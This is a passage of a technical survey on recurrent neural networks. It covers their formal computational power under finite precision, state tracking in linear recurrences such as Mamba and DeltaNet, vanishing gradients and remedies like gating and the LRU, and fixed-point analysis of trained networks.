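A stack of n symbols needs 2n bits inside a single unit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that a 32-bit number runs out of room after about 15 pushes. The simulation also needs unlimited time, because it reads the whole input and then keeps updating for as long as the program runs. Networks in practice make one update per input item and then answer.

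The theorem fails without unlimited precision. A network of 100 units with 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ different hidden states, so its update rule amounts to a finite table that gives the next state for each state and input. Such a machine is a finite automaton, and the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize are the regular languages. No finite automaton can check, for strings of every length, that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's, because it would need a different state for each possible number of a's. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), the simplest recurrent networks, which use hard thresholds, recognize only regular languages when they have finite precision and make one update per symbol. When both restrictions are lifted, recurrent networks can recognize any language that a Turing machine can.

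*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that recurrent networks with integer weights have the power of finite automata, those with rational weights have the power of Turing machines, and those with arbitrary real weights can compute more than Turing machines. A real number has infinitely many digits, which could encode the answers to questions that no program can answer. Much of the power in these theorems therefore comes from the digits, and networks used in practice store only a few digits per number.

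### Counting

Every practical network is a finite automaton, but that description is too coarse to be much use because it puts a network that can count to 16 million in the same class as one that fails at 40. Weiss and colleagues compared architectures by whether they can count easily. They used a counter machine, which is a finite automaton with a few extra registers that it can raise by 1, lower by 1 or compare with zero. To check a string of n a's followed by n b's, the machine counts up on each a, counts down on each b, and accepts if it ends at zero. With two counters it can also check for n a's, then n b's, then n c's. It can't recognize palindromes, because that requires remembering the order of the symbols.

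An LSTM can count because its gates for keeping and writing are separate. With both fully open, its memory cell follows

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + (new value)

and the new value can be close to +1 or −1. A GRU's new state is always an average of the old state and the candidate, which both lie between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. A vanilla tanh network has the same problem. Either one can squeeze a count into small steps inside the range, but the steps that fit 100 items will not fit 1,000. A vanilla network can count if it replaces tanh with the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones alone.

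In the 2018 experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units on strings of a's and b's with n up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. The GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at n = 39, inside its training range. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. Plots of the LSTM's memory cell showed the value of one unit rising and then falling, as the construction predicts, but the counting was inexact. For example, the value might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by 0.98 for each b, and these errors add up over a long string.

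*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) seems to contradict part of this, since it proves that finite-precision ReLU networks and GRUs are both exactly as powerful as finite automata. The disagreement is probably over what "finite precision" means. A counter needs only about log₂ n bits to reach n, so Weiss and colleagues treat it as unlimited, but a counter stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number stops at 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes it. That limit hardly matters for most sequences, whereas a limit of 15 pushes is serious. In 2020 Merrill and co-authors built such distinctions into a formal hierarchy of recurrent architectures. It sorts them by how their memory grows with the input and by whether a weighted automaton, one whose transitions carry numbers, can describe their update.

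### Nested brackets

Counting is enough to check brackets of one type, such as (()()), but not of two. The strings ([]) and ([)] contain the same symbols, but only the first is properly nested. To tell them apart, a network needs a stack, which stores the open brackets in the order they appeared.

If nesting has a maximum depth, the stack has a maximum size and a finite automaton is enough. With k types of bracket and a depth of at most m, the number of possible stacks is

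1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ

so any device needs roughly m log₂ k bits to keep them apart. Two types of bracket nested up to 10 deep give 2,047 possible stacks, which fit in 11 bits. A network that gave each stack its own unit would need 2,047 units. Hewitt and co-authors proved in 2020 that a recurrent network can generate such strings with a number of units proportional to m log k, and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Their result uses ordinary finite precision. For explaining networks that read language it is probably more relevant than the Turing theorem, since sentences rarely nest very deeply.

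### The price of parallel training

A vanilla network, LSTM or GRU has to compute its states in order, so a sequence of a million items takes a million steps, however many processors are available. Linear recurrences avoid this. Applying one linear update after another gives a single linear update:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

Processors can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 items, this takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. This method doesn't work for tanh updates, because two in a row don't reduce to a single tanh update.

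State tracking tests what linear networks lose. It means correctly keeping track of a system's current state through a sequence of updates. For example, five people each hold a coin, a text lists a long series of swaps between them, and the reader has to say who ends up with which coin. A vanilla network can do this by storing the current arrangement in its hidden state.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, argue that the state-space models S4 and Mamba cannot keep track of arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Their proof uses circuit complexity. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, where each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. In NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's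 length. Tracking the rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

The proof starts from the explicit formula for a linear recurrence's state, where the only difficult part is multiplying many A matrices together. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A changes with the input but is diagonal, so the product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. Fixed-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product and everything else in the models, so S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰, as transformers are.

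The conclusion therefore assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most researchers in the field believe but no one has proved. The theorem also assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of bits used to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* relaxed the last condition in 2025, allowing the number of bits to grow as any fixed power of the length. If the two classes differ, neither model can follow five coins through arbitrarily many swaps, evaluate code in general, or follow a chess game from a list of each move's starting and finishing squares.

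Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained small models to compose rearrangements of five objects. One-layer vanilla networks succeeded at every length tested, up to about 20 items. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, as predicted. But they also needed more layers on a second problem, which is in TC⁰, and the theorem doesn't predict this. Either these models can express only part of TC⁰ or training failed to find the solution, and the experiment doesn't show which.

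The same paper removes this limit by making A a full matrix that changes with the input. Each input can then apply its own rearrangement, and one layer can simulate any finite automaton. A one-layer model of this kind learned the task. It still trains in parallel, but multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation, so later work has looked for matrices that need less.

### Parity and the missing minus sign

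The simplest state-tracking task is parity, or determining whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. It is like tracking a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. Fixed-depth circuits can compute parity, so the theorem about S4 and Mamba doesn't rule it out, but Mamba still can't compute parity for strings of every length.

A linear recurrence with a single number as its state can track parity with the rule

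hₜ = a(xₜ) hₜ₋₁, with a(1) = −1 and a(0) = 1

Starting from h₀ = 1, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the states −1, −1, 1 and −1. The last state is negative, so the number of 1s is odd. The state is always exactly 1 or −1, so rounding errors never build up, and the rule works for inputs of any length.

Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so under this rule a state that starts positive never becomes negative. In exact arithmetic, the state's size could still encode parity. If a(1) = 0.5, for example, the state after t ones is 0.5ᵗ, which determines t. But in 32-bit arithmetic this state becomes 0 at about the 150th one, and from then on odd and even counts give the same state. Adding an input term doesn't help, because on a long run of ones the state still either approaches a limit from one side or grows without bound, while the correct parity keeps alternating.

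Counting the ones and taking the remainder after division by 2 would also work in exact arithmetic. However, the count eventually becomes too large for any fixed number of bits, and the next layer would have to learn a function that keeps alternating between 0 and 1 as the count grows.

With finite precision and any fixed number of layers, a linear recurrence can track parity at every length only if some layer can produce a matrix A with a negative or complex eigenvalue. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) credit Sarrof and co-authors with proving this for diagonal matrices, and extend the result to all others. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about circuits.

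Grazzi and colleagues fix this by replacing Mamba's multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The change requires no extra computation, and because no multiplier exceeds 1 in size, repeated multiplication can't make the state grow.

They make the same change to DeltaNet, a linear recurrence whose matrix is

A = I − βkkᵀ

The matrix I leaves the state unchanged, and k is a direction of length 1 that depends on the input. A multiplies the state's component along k by 1 − β and keeps the components perpendicular to k the same. That factor is never negative when β is between 0 and 1, but if β can go up to 2, the factor can reach −1, which makes A a mirror reflection. For two units and k = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection exchanges the units' values, which is a swap of two coins. Any rearrangement is a series of swaps, so a product of enough reflections can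 produce it.

Counting in threes takes more than negative numbers. The state has to return to its start after three steps, as it does when rotated by 120 degrees each time, and such a rotation has complex eigenvalues. A diagonal matrix of real numbers can't produce this rotation, but products of DeltaNet's matrices can, because two reflections make a rotation. Grazzi and colleagues prove that with enough such products and enough layers, a linear recurrence can simulate any finite automaton. In the worst case, though, the number of layers their construction needs grows exponentially with the number of states in the automaton.

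They trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. On parity, the change raised Mamba's score from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000. On modular arithmetic, which needs more than a sign flip, DeltaNet's score rose from 0.314 to 0.971, but Mamba's rose only to 0.241. These results are from 2024, and not all designers have adopted the change. *M²RNN* (2026) still describes positive eigenvalues as typical of Mamba and of Gated DeltaNet, a later variant of DeltaNet.

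### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Two designs from 2025 use richer matrices with a moderate amount of computation. According to *M²RNN*, Siems and co-authors use products of several reflections at each step, and Terzić and co-authors use sparse matrices that rearrange and rescale the state's entries.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places these designs and the nonlinear networks in one hierarchy. Each row of the table gives a class of problems that contains everything the network can compute, and every class contains the ones above it.

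| Network | Class | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| S4, Mamba | TC⁰ | Parity |
| Linear, with matrices that rearrange and rescale | NC¹ | Following five coins through any swaps |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 (a similar design) | PNC¹ | Multiplying a long list of 3 × 3 matrices and checking the sign of one entry |
| Nonlinear, bits growing with the logarithm of the length | L | Following arrows through a graph |
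| Nonlinear, bits growing as a power of the length | P | Any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A model in a class can't necessarily solve every problem in that class. Mamba, for example, fails at parity. The main new theorem is that no linear recurrence, whatever its matrices, can solve problems outside PNC¹. For inputs of 64,000 to a million items, a circuit for a problem in PNC¹ needs only about three times the depth of an NC¹ circuit, while the best known circuits for the hardest problems in L need 16 to 20 times the depth. Linear recurrences therefore train quickly because they are limited to problems that shallower circuits can solve. The gaps between the classes are conjectures, however, and the problems in P and L might turn out to be easier than expected.

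The graph problem illustrates a limit of linear networks. The input is a list of arrows between numbered points, given in order, with at most one arrow leaving each point. The task is to decide whether the path from a given start reaches a given target. A nonlinear network can store its current point, compare it with the start of each new arrow, and move to the arrow's end when they match. A linear network can't make this comparison when the number of points is unlimited, because A in a linear recurrence depends on the input but never on the state.

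Merrill and colleagues trained five architectures on graphs of up to 100 points and tested them on graphs of up to 300. All did well within the training range, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect beyond it. On matrix multiplication with remainders, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network did well, while Mamba and the transformer did badly even at the lengths they had trained on. Using a nonlinear network may also sacrifice less parallelism than it seems, since researchers can now run some of these networks in parallel by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones. For sufficiently predictable networks, the time this takes grows as the square of the logarithm of the sequence length, which agrees with the theory.

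*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) shows that no number of layers allows state tracking on arbitrarily long sequences if the nonlinear functions sit only between layers and inputs are only added to the state, never multiplied by it. The parity rule is consistent with this result because its input multiplies the state.

Linear networks have more trouble when the state is uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers a network that must keep a probability for each possible state and update it when the text gives partial information about the state. When some states are ruled out, the remaining probabilities must be divided by their sum so that they again add up to 1, and this division is not linear. Without it, the stored numbers can shrink toward zero. The paper presents this as strong evidence, not as a proof covering every possible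 encoding. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that linear recurrences have poor recall despite their better state tracking, because a fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information about the past.

### Possible weights and trained weights

The positive theorems all show that some choice of weights can perform a given computation, but they don't show that gradient descent will find those weights. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023) extends the Turing result to networks that assign probabilities to text, but explicitly does not suggest that trained networks work like its constructions. Weiss and colleagues think training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights. Researchers have to examine a trained network to learn what training did find, for instance by extracting an automaton from it.

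The negative theorems apply more directly to trained networks, since training can't find weights that don't exist. But they only rule out a network that works on sequences of every length. A network that must fail on some long sequences may still handle all the sequences it is given in practice. For example, Mamba with enough layers learned to compose rearrangements on short sequences.

Even when a solution is known to exist, whether a network learns it can depend on the training run. The sLSTM, a nonlinear gated network, can in principle simulate any finite automaton, and a small automaton is enough for modular arithmetic without brackets. Its developers reported a perfect score of 1.00 on that task, but when Grazzi and colleagues trained it on the same task, their best of three runs scored 0.787.

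## Why is long memory hard to train, and what does theory say about the remedies?

A person can easily choose a weight that makes a single unit hold one bit indefinitely. Finding such weights by gradient descent is much harder, because the gradient for an early step depends on a long product of slopes.

### One factor for every step

Suppose a network makes an error at step t because of how it handled an item at a much earlier step k. To correct the weights, gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the state hₖ would have changed hₜ. Such a change passes through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by that step's Jacobian:

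∂hₜ/∂hₖ = Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ … Jₖ₊₁

In a vanilla network, each factor is Jᵢ = Dᵢ W, where W is the recurrent matrix and Dᵢ holds the slopes of the tanh curves at step i. Every earlier step's contribution to the slope for W contains a product of these factors.

With a single unit, the factors are ordinary numbers. If each is 0.9, their product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the gradient is said to vanish. If each is 1.1, the product is about 13,800, and the gradient is said to explode. A vanished gradient is still nonzero, but it is tiny compared with the contributions from recent steps. With factors of 0.9, an item five steps back has more than 20,000 times the influence of one 100 steps back, so training fits the recent past and barely adjusts to anything earlier.

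Sepp Hochreiter described the problem in a 1991 diploma thesis, and Pascanu and colleagues later gave general conditions for it. In a linear network, distant contributions vanish if the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1 in size, and they can explode only if it is above 1. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so Pascanu and colleagues use the same threshold for tanh networks. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 1/4, which raises the threshold to 4. Strictly, their proof needs the largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector and may be larger than any eigenvalue.

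The one-bit memory with w = 2 shows why choosing better starting weights is not enough. At its resting values of ±0.96, the slope is 0.17, and ten factors of 0.17 multiply to about 0.00000002. The unit keeps its bit by shrinking every small disturbance, which also shrinks the gradient, since the gradient measures the effect of small disturbances. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi identified this trade-off in 1994: the more firmly a network of this kind holds information, the less gradient descent can learn about how that information got there.

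At a state of 0, on the border between the two basins, the slope is 2, so ten steps multiply a disturbance by about 1,000. Pascanu and colleagues show that crossing such a border is enough to make gradients explode. They picture the loss as a landscape with a steep wall, where a single ordinary step can move the weights far away. Their remedy, clipping, shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold to that length and keeps its direction.

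Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients. In a 2012 experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained networks to report the order of two symbols that appeared at the beginning and in the middle of a long stream. Gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, with or without clipping. When they added a penalty for changes in the size of the error signal as it travels back, gradient descent succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. The penalty also moves a network away from its attractors and closer to the borders between them, where gradients explode, so training still needs clipping.

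### How long a mode lasts

In a linear recurrence, the state's component along each special direction of the matrix, known as a mode, shrinks by its eigenvalue λ at every step. Its time constant is

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

A mode with |λ| below 1 shrinks to about 37% of its starting value after τ steps, where τ is its time constant. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. If the eigenvalue is complex, the decay rate depends only on its magnitude, because its angle determines how fast the state rotates.

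A memory of 1,000 steps therefore requires an eigenvalue within about 0.001 of 1, and an eigenvalue slightly above 1 makes the mode grow instead of decay. The Jacobian's eigenvalues also give time constants for a nonlinear network near a fixed point, and researchers have measured them in networks trained to judge the sentiment of text.

### Random networks and the edge of chaos

Training starts from random weights, so it helps to know what a large random network does. Physicists had studied this before the gradient problem had a name. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, analysed a network of N units in continuous time, which one can write as

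dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(g hⱼ)

Each weight Wᵢⱼ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and the gain g sets the overall strength of the connections. The network is stationary below a critical gain and chaotic above it.

The eigenvalues of W explain why the change happens at g = 1. When N is large, they spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. Near silence (h = 0), tanh is almost a straight line, so the gain stretches the disc to radius g, and the term −hᵢ moves its centre to −1. Silence is an attractor as long as the whole disc lies to the left of 0, which means g below 1. Above 1, small activity grows until the flat ends of tanh limit it, and it then fluctuates irregularly without settling. Two nearly identical states move apart exponentially fast, which is what physicists mean by chaos. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*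 (2024) finds that chaos appears suddenly if tanh, which is steepest at 0, is replaced by a curve that is less steep there than on either side.

Sompolinsky and colleagues' method, mean-field theory, avoids following individual units. Each unit receives a sum of very many randomly weighted signals, and such a sum behaves like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The amount of noise depends on how active the units are, which in turn depends on the noise they receive. The theory looks for an amount that reproduces itself. For a vanilla network that updates in steps, with no input and weights of variance g²/N, the condition is

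q = g² × average of tanh²(√q z)

where q is the variance of the total arriving at a unit and z is a standard bell-curve random number. Since tanh²(x) is always smaller than x² except at 0, the right-hand side is smaller than q whenever q is above 0 and g is at most 1. The only solution is then silence. Above 1 a second solution appears, with steady activity. One equation has replaced N coupled ones, and it becomes exact as N grows without limit.

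Engelken, Wolf and Abbott calculated in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* that chaotic activity occupies far fewer dimensions than the network has units, although the number of dimensions grows with the size of the network.

Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, used mean-field theory to calculate how long a recurrent network with random weights retains a signal. If two copies of a network read different openings and then identical text, the dissimilarity between their states is multiplied by a factor χ at each step. When χ is below 1, the copies converge and the network loses the difference between the openings, with a time constant of −1/ln χ. When χ is above 1, the difference grows, but so does any noise. Signals last longest at χ = 1, the edge of chaos. The average squared size of the gradient is also multiplied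 by χ at each step back through time, so χ = 1 prevents both vanishing and exploding gradients.

This edge exists only if the two copies receive the same later inputs. Different later inputs push the states apart even if the copies started out identical, and the sharp transition disappears. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise from later inputs fundamentally limits the memory of a vanilla network with random weights.

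They tested the theory by showing networks a handwritten digit, then between 10 and 1,000 random inputs, and training them to name the digit. The longest delay at which training worked closely followed the predicted time constant only when the network had fresh random weights at each step, which the theory assumes to make the mathematics tractable. Real recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, and with reused weights the match was only qualitative. On digits fed in as 196 pieces, a vanilla network initialized at the edge of chaos reached 90% accuracy after 750 training steps, while one initialized elsewhere needed over 16,000.

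The theory describes a network before its first training step. Unlike some other mean-field theories, it does not describe how training changes the weights.

### How a gate makes a slow mode

If a GRU unit's gate z is constant and its candidate value is 0, its update reduces to hₜ = z hₜ₋₁, so the unit is a mode with eigenvalue z.

The network computes z by passing a weighted total, a, through a sigmoid:

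z = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Putting this into the formula for the time constant gives τ = 1/ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Once the total a is more than about 2, this is close to eᵃ, so adding 1 to the total multiplies the memory by about 2.7. A total of 0 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 2 gives about 8, 5 gives about 150 and 7 gives about 1,100. The network can therefore remember for 1,000 steps with a moderate total of about 7, and an error of 0.1 in that total changes the memory by only about 10%. The eigenvalue also can't exceed 1, whatever the total.

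A state can influence the next one directly or through the gate, because the total fed into the gate's sigmoid depends on the previous state. The sigmoid's slope is z(1 − z), where z is its output, so the influence through the gate fades as z approaches 1. The direct factor also approaches 1, so a product of direct factors shrinks slowly.

A gate fixed near 1 would be of little use, since it would let in only a tiny part of each new candidate. The network recomputes the gate at every step, so it can lower the gate's value when something worth storing arrives and raise it again afterwards. This partly avoids the trade-off that Bengio and colleagues found, because the state persists without an attractor pulling it back.

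Chen and colleagues extended mean-field theory to a simplified gated network called the minimalRNN. As the constant offset in its gates increases, χ approaches 1 however much the later inputs differ, so the noise limit on vanilla networks no longer applies. In their 2018 experiments, the gated network was trainable over a much wider range of starting weights than the vanilla one, even when trained for a tenth as many steps.

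*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) analyses a random gated network in continuous time. The network has update gates, which set how fast each unit changes, and output gates, which set how strongly each unit affects the others. If the update gates are always either fully open or fully closed, about half of them are closed at any moment. Each closed gate freezes its unit and adds an eigenvalue of 0, which in continuous time means neither growth nor decay. Frozen units also can't pass on disturbances, so the network needs stronger connections to become chaotic.

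With the output gates fixed half open, chaos can begin at a gain of 2 if the update gates are ordinary, but only at about 6.2 if they are perfect switches. Between those values, the network with perfect switches has a large set of states at which it can rest. A comparable ungated network is on the boundary between decay and chaos only at a gain of exactly 1. Theorists usually had to tune weights precisely or build in special symmetries to get a line attractor, while gates produce something close to one over a wide range of random weights. In a simulation with steep but imperfect gates, an input along a slow direction left a trace long after it ended, while inputs in other directions faded quickly. With imperfect gates, the state eventually drifts and the memory is lost.

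Briefly closing the output gates erases the network's memory by letting its state decay to 0. But for some settings, the gates can also make a quiet network chaotic under constant input, whereas inputs usually calm ungated networks. For other settings, the number of unstable fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units but has almost no visible effect on the network's behavior, so listing a network's fixed points may not explain what it does.

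### Stable gradients are not enough

These remedies all try to keep the product of Jacobians from vanishing or exploding. *Recurrent neural networks* (Zucchet and Orvieto, 2024) shows that long memories remain hard to learn even when the product does neither, because a small change in a recurrent weight acts again at every step, and a state with longer memory retains more of these repeated effects.

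One linear unit is enough to demonstrate it:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If the input is always 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − λ), and its slope with respect to λ is 1/(1 − λ)². It is 100 for λ = 0.9 but a million for λ = 0.999. Each step still shrinks disturbances, so this is not an explosion in the usual sense. Changing λ from 0.9 to 0.9001 lengthens the time constant by a hundredth of a step, while the same change at 0.999 lengthens it by more than 100 steps. A learning rate small enough to train the long memory is therefore far too small for the short one.

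Zucchet and Orvieto derive general formulas for random inputs. The table applies them to inputs that are independent from step to step, with variance 1. "Typical" means the square root of the average square. The last column includes a remedy that the next part of this section explains.

| λ | Time constant (steps) | Typical state | Typical slope with respect to λ | Typical slope after the remedy |
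|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 7.1 | 501 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 22 | 15,800 | 0.71 |

Each tenfold increase in memory multiplies the slope by about 32 but the state by only about 3.

In a network with a full matrix, every entry usually affects every eigenvalue, so the sensitivity spreads over all the weights. Researchers had tried keeping the matrix orthogonal, which fixes the size of all its eigenvalues at 1 and stops gradients from vanishing or exploding in a linear network. But the weights of such a matrix may still be too sensitive to learn easily. A diagonal matrix concentrates the same sensitivity in its few diagonal entries, which are its eigenvalues. Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, can then take small steps for those entries and large ones for the other weights.

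Zucchet and Orvieto checked this by training linear networks to imitate another linear network with a long memory. Networks with full matrices did badly as the memory grew. Restricting the matrix to small blocks along the diagonal removed most of this problem, even though it left the network slightly less able to represent other networks. The steepest directions of the loss surface were about as steep as before, but they now lined up with individual weights.

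### A better dial for the eigenvalue

Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, had already built a network with the necessary remedies, the Linear Recurrent Unit or LRU. Its recurrence is linear and diagonal, and training adjusts each eigenvalue through two other numbers, ν and θ:

λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ)

The angle θ sets how fast the state turns. The size of λ is exp(−exp(ν)), which is always below 1, so training can't make the recurrence unstable. The time constant is exactly e⁻ᵛ, so lowering ν by 2.3 multiplies the memory by 10, whether from 10 steps to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. A sigmoid gate has nearly the same relation between its input and its time constant, with the sign reversed.

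The LRU also multiplies each input by a factor that starts at √(1 − |λ|²), because a mode with a long memory adds up many inputs and would otherwise grow large. With this scaling, the slope with respect to ν hardly changes as the memory lengthens (last column of the table). The remedies work less well when neighbouring inputs are similar. With a constant input, the slope still rises from about 14 at λ = 0.99 to 45 at 0.999, though without the remedies it would rise from 10,000 to a million.

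The eigenvalues' starting values also matter. If they are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, as in a large random matrix, only 2% have a magnitude above 0.99 and can retain information for 100 steps. Orvieto and colleagues instead start the eigenvalues on a ring closer to the disc's edge.

They added these changes one at a time and tested each version on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences. On colour pictures read as sequences, removing tanh from the recurrence raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.2%, and switching to a diagonal matrix raised it to 86.5%. On Pathfinder, where the network must decide whether a line joins two marked points, versions with a full matrix did no better than guessing, but the stable formula for λ brought accuracy to 93.5%. On PathX, a version of Pathfinder with 16,000 items per sequence, the LRU also needed the input scaling and small starting angles.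 It then scored 94.2%, compared with 96.4% for the state-space model S4. These 2023 results come from a benchmark chosen for long memory and do not establish how well the LRU handles language.

The angle θ of a complex eigenvalue λ remains hard to learn. Zucchet and Orvieto find that the state becomes more sensitive to θ as |λ| approaches 1, and that the obvious correction makes learning worse. They suggest this may be why many recent state-space models use only real numbers. If so, designers have made training easier by limiting what the models can compute, since a linear recurrence needs complex eigenvalues to count modulo 3.

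Zucchet and Orvieto's theory is exact only for linear recurrences with fixed eigenvalues. In untrained networks given real text, GRUs behaved much as the theory predicts, and an LRU's gradients stayed under control except those for the eigenvalues' angles. Zucchet and Orvieto expect Mamba to behave similarly, but the theory doesn't strictly cover it because Mamba's eigenvalues vary with the input.

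### Which came first, the theory or the design?

The LSTM of 1997 was designed in direct response to the analysis of vanishing gradients. In its original form, a unit's connection to itself had a fixed weight of 1, so the gradient could not shrink along that path. By contrast, Tomas Mikolov was already using a version of gradient clipping in language models when he, Pascanu and Bengio worked out why it should help.

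Most of the theory about gates came after their invention. Chen and colleagues published their account 21 years after the LSTM and used it to derive better starting weights, not a new kind of gate. Zucchet and Orvieto later argued that the sigmoid in a forget gate reduces the sensitivity to weights much as the LRU's exponentials do, a benefit the gate's inventors were not aiming for.

Theory guided the design of S4 but may not explain its success. Its designers took their starting matrices from a theory of how to summarise a signal with polynomials, but later experiments found that other starting values often work as well. Orvieto and colleagues attribute the performance instead to eigenvalues near 1, a formula that keeps them stable, and sensible scaling of the inputs. To support this, they built the LRU with those features but without the polynomials, and it roughly matched S4. They adopted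 the LRU's diagonal matrix mainly for speed and were surprised that it also improved accuracy, which Zucchet and Orvieto's analysis of Adam explained a year later.

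## How can the mechanism of a trained recurrent network be found?

To find out how a particular trained network works, researchers often look for the points where its hidden state stops moving or nearly stops, a method that comes from Sussillo and Barak's 2013 work. Attractors and the border between them completely explained the one-unit memory, and researchers hope a similar map will explain a network of a thousand units.

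### Looking for places where the state stands still

In continuous time a network with no input, or a constant one, obeys dx/dt = F(x), where x is the hidden state and F(x) is its velocity. Sussillo and Barak define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed, the formula for the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 1. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so finding fixed points becomes a matter of making q as small as possible. The search has five steps:

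1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Pick many of these states at random as starting points.
3. From each one, adjust the state to lower q until q stops falling. The weights stay as training left them.
4. Keep the end points where q is zero to within numerical error (fixed points) and, if the task calls for it, those where q is merely very small (slow points).
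5. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each point.

The search needs many starting points because q usually has many low places, and each descent finds only one of them.

Running the network forwards finds attractors, because the state ends up at one. Running the equations backwards finds points that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, because a saddle repels the state along some directions forwards in time and along the others backwards. For example, two unconnected copies of the unit with w = 2 have a saddle at (0.96, 0). If they start at (0.9, 0.3), they end at the attractor (0.96, 0.96) when run forwards and at (0, 0) when run backwards. Lowering q from the same start leads to the saddle, because the second unit moves more slowly the closer it is to 0, even though its own dynamics would carry it away.

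The eigenvalues then show what each point could do for the network. In continuous time the main cases are:

| Eigenvalues at the point | Nearby states | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| All real parts negative | Return to the point | Holding one of several alternatives |
| One positive, the rest with negative real parts | Approach, then leave in one of two directions | Deciding between two alternatives |
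| One close to 0, the rest with negative real parts | Return to a line and stay where they land | Storing a quantity |
| A complex pair with a positive real part, the rest with negative real parts | Spiral outwards | Starting a rhythm |

### Why slow points count

For a small displacement δ from a state x*, the velocity is approximately

F(x* + δ) ≈ F(x*) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian at x* and the formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of δ. The linear picture is useful where Jδ is larger than both F(x*) and the omitted terms. At a fixed point F(x*) is zero, so some region around the point always qualifies. At a slow point F(x*) is small but not zero. The displacement then has to be large enough for Jδ to outweigh the leftover velocity and small enough for the curvature not to matter, which gives a ring-shaped region.

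When a constant input of −0.6 removes the one-bit memory's upper attractor, a slow point remains near 0.74. The state moves by only 0.034 per step there, and it spends six of the twelve steps of its fall to zero between 0.82 and 0.62. Sussillo and Barak call such a remnant the ghost of a fixed point. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would miss the slow point that makes the fall take so long.

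Few tasks need a memory that lasts forever, so trained networks usually don't need exact fixed points. In one experiment, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to receive pulses of random size and output the average of the last two. The network had to store two numbers. Training produced a plane of slow points with only two fixed points on it, whereas a designer might have used a plane of fixed points, with one direction for each number. At every slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and activity in the other 98 directions decayed quickly. The state drifted visibly along the plane over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to cause much error.

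They checked this description by replacing the network with a set of linear systems, using the one for the nearest of 2,000 slow points at each moment. These systems stored a new pulse fairly accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067. The error was about eleven times larger, 0.074, when they moved the previous pulse into second place. So the plane explains where the network keeps the two numbers, but the linear approximation describes less accurately how it shifts them.

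### Three bits in a thousand units

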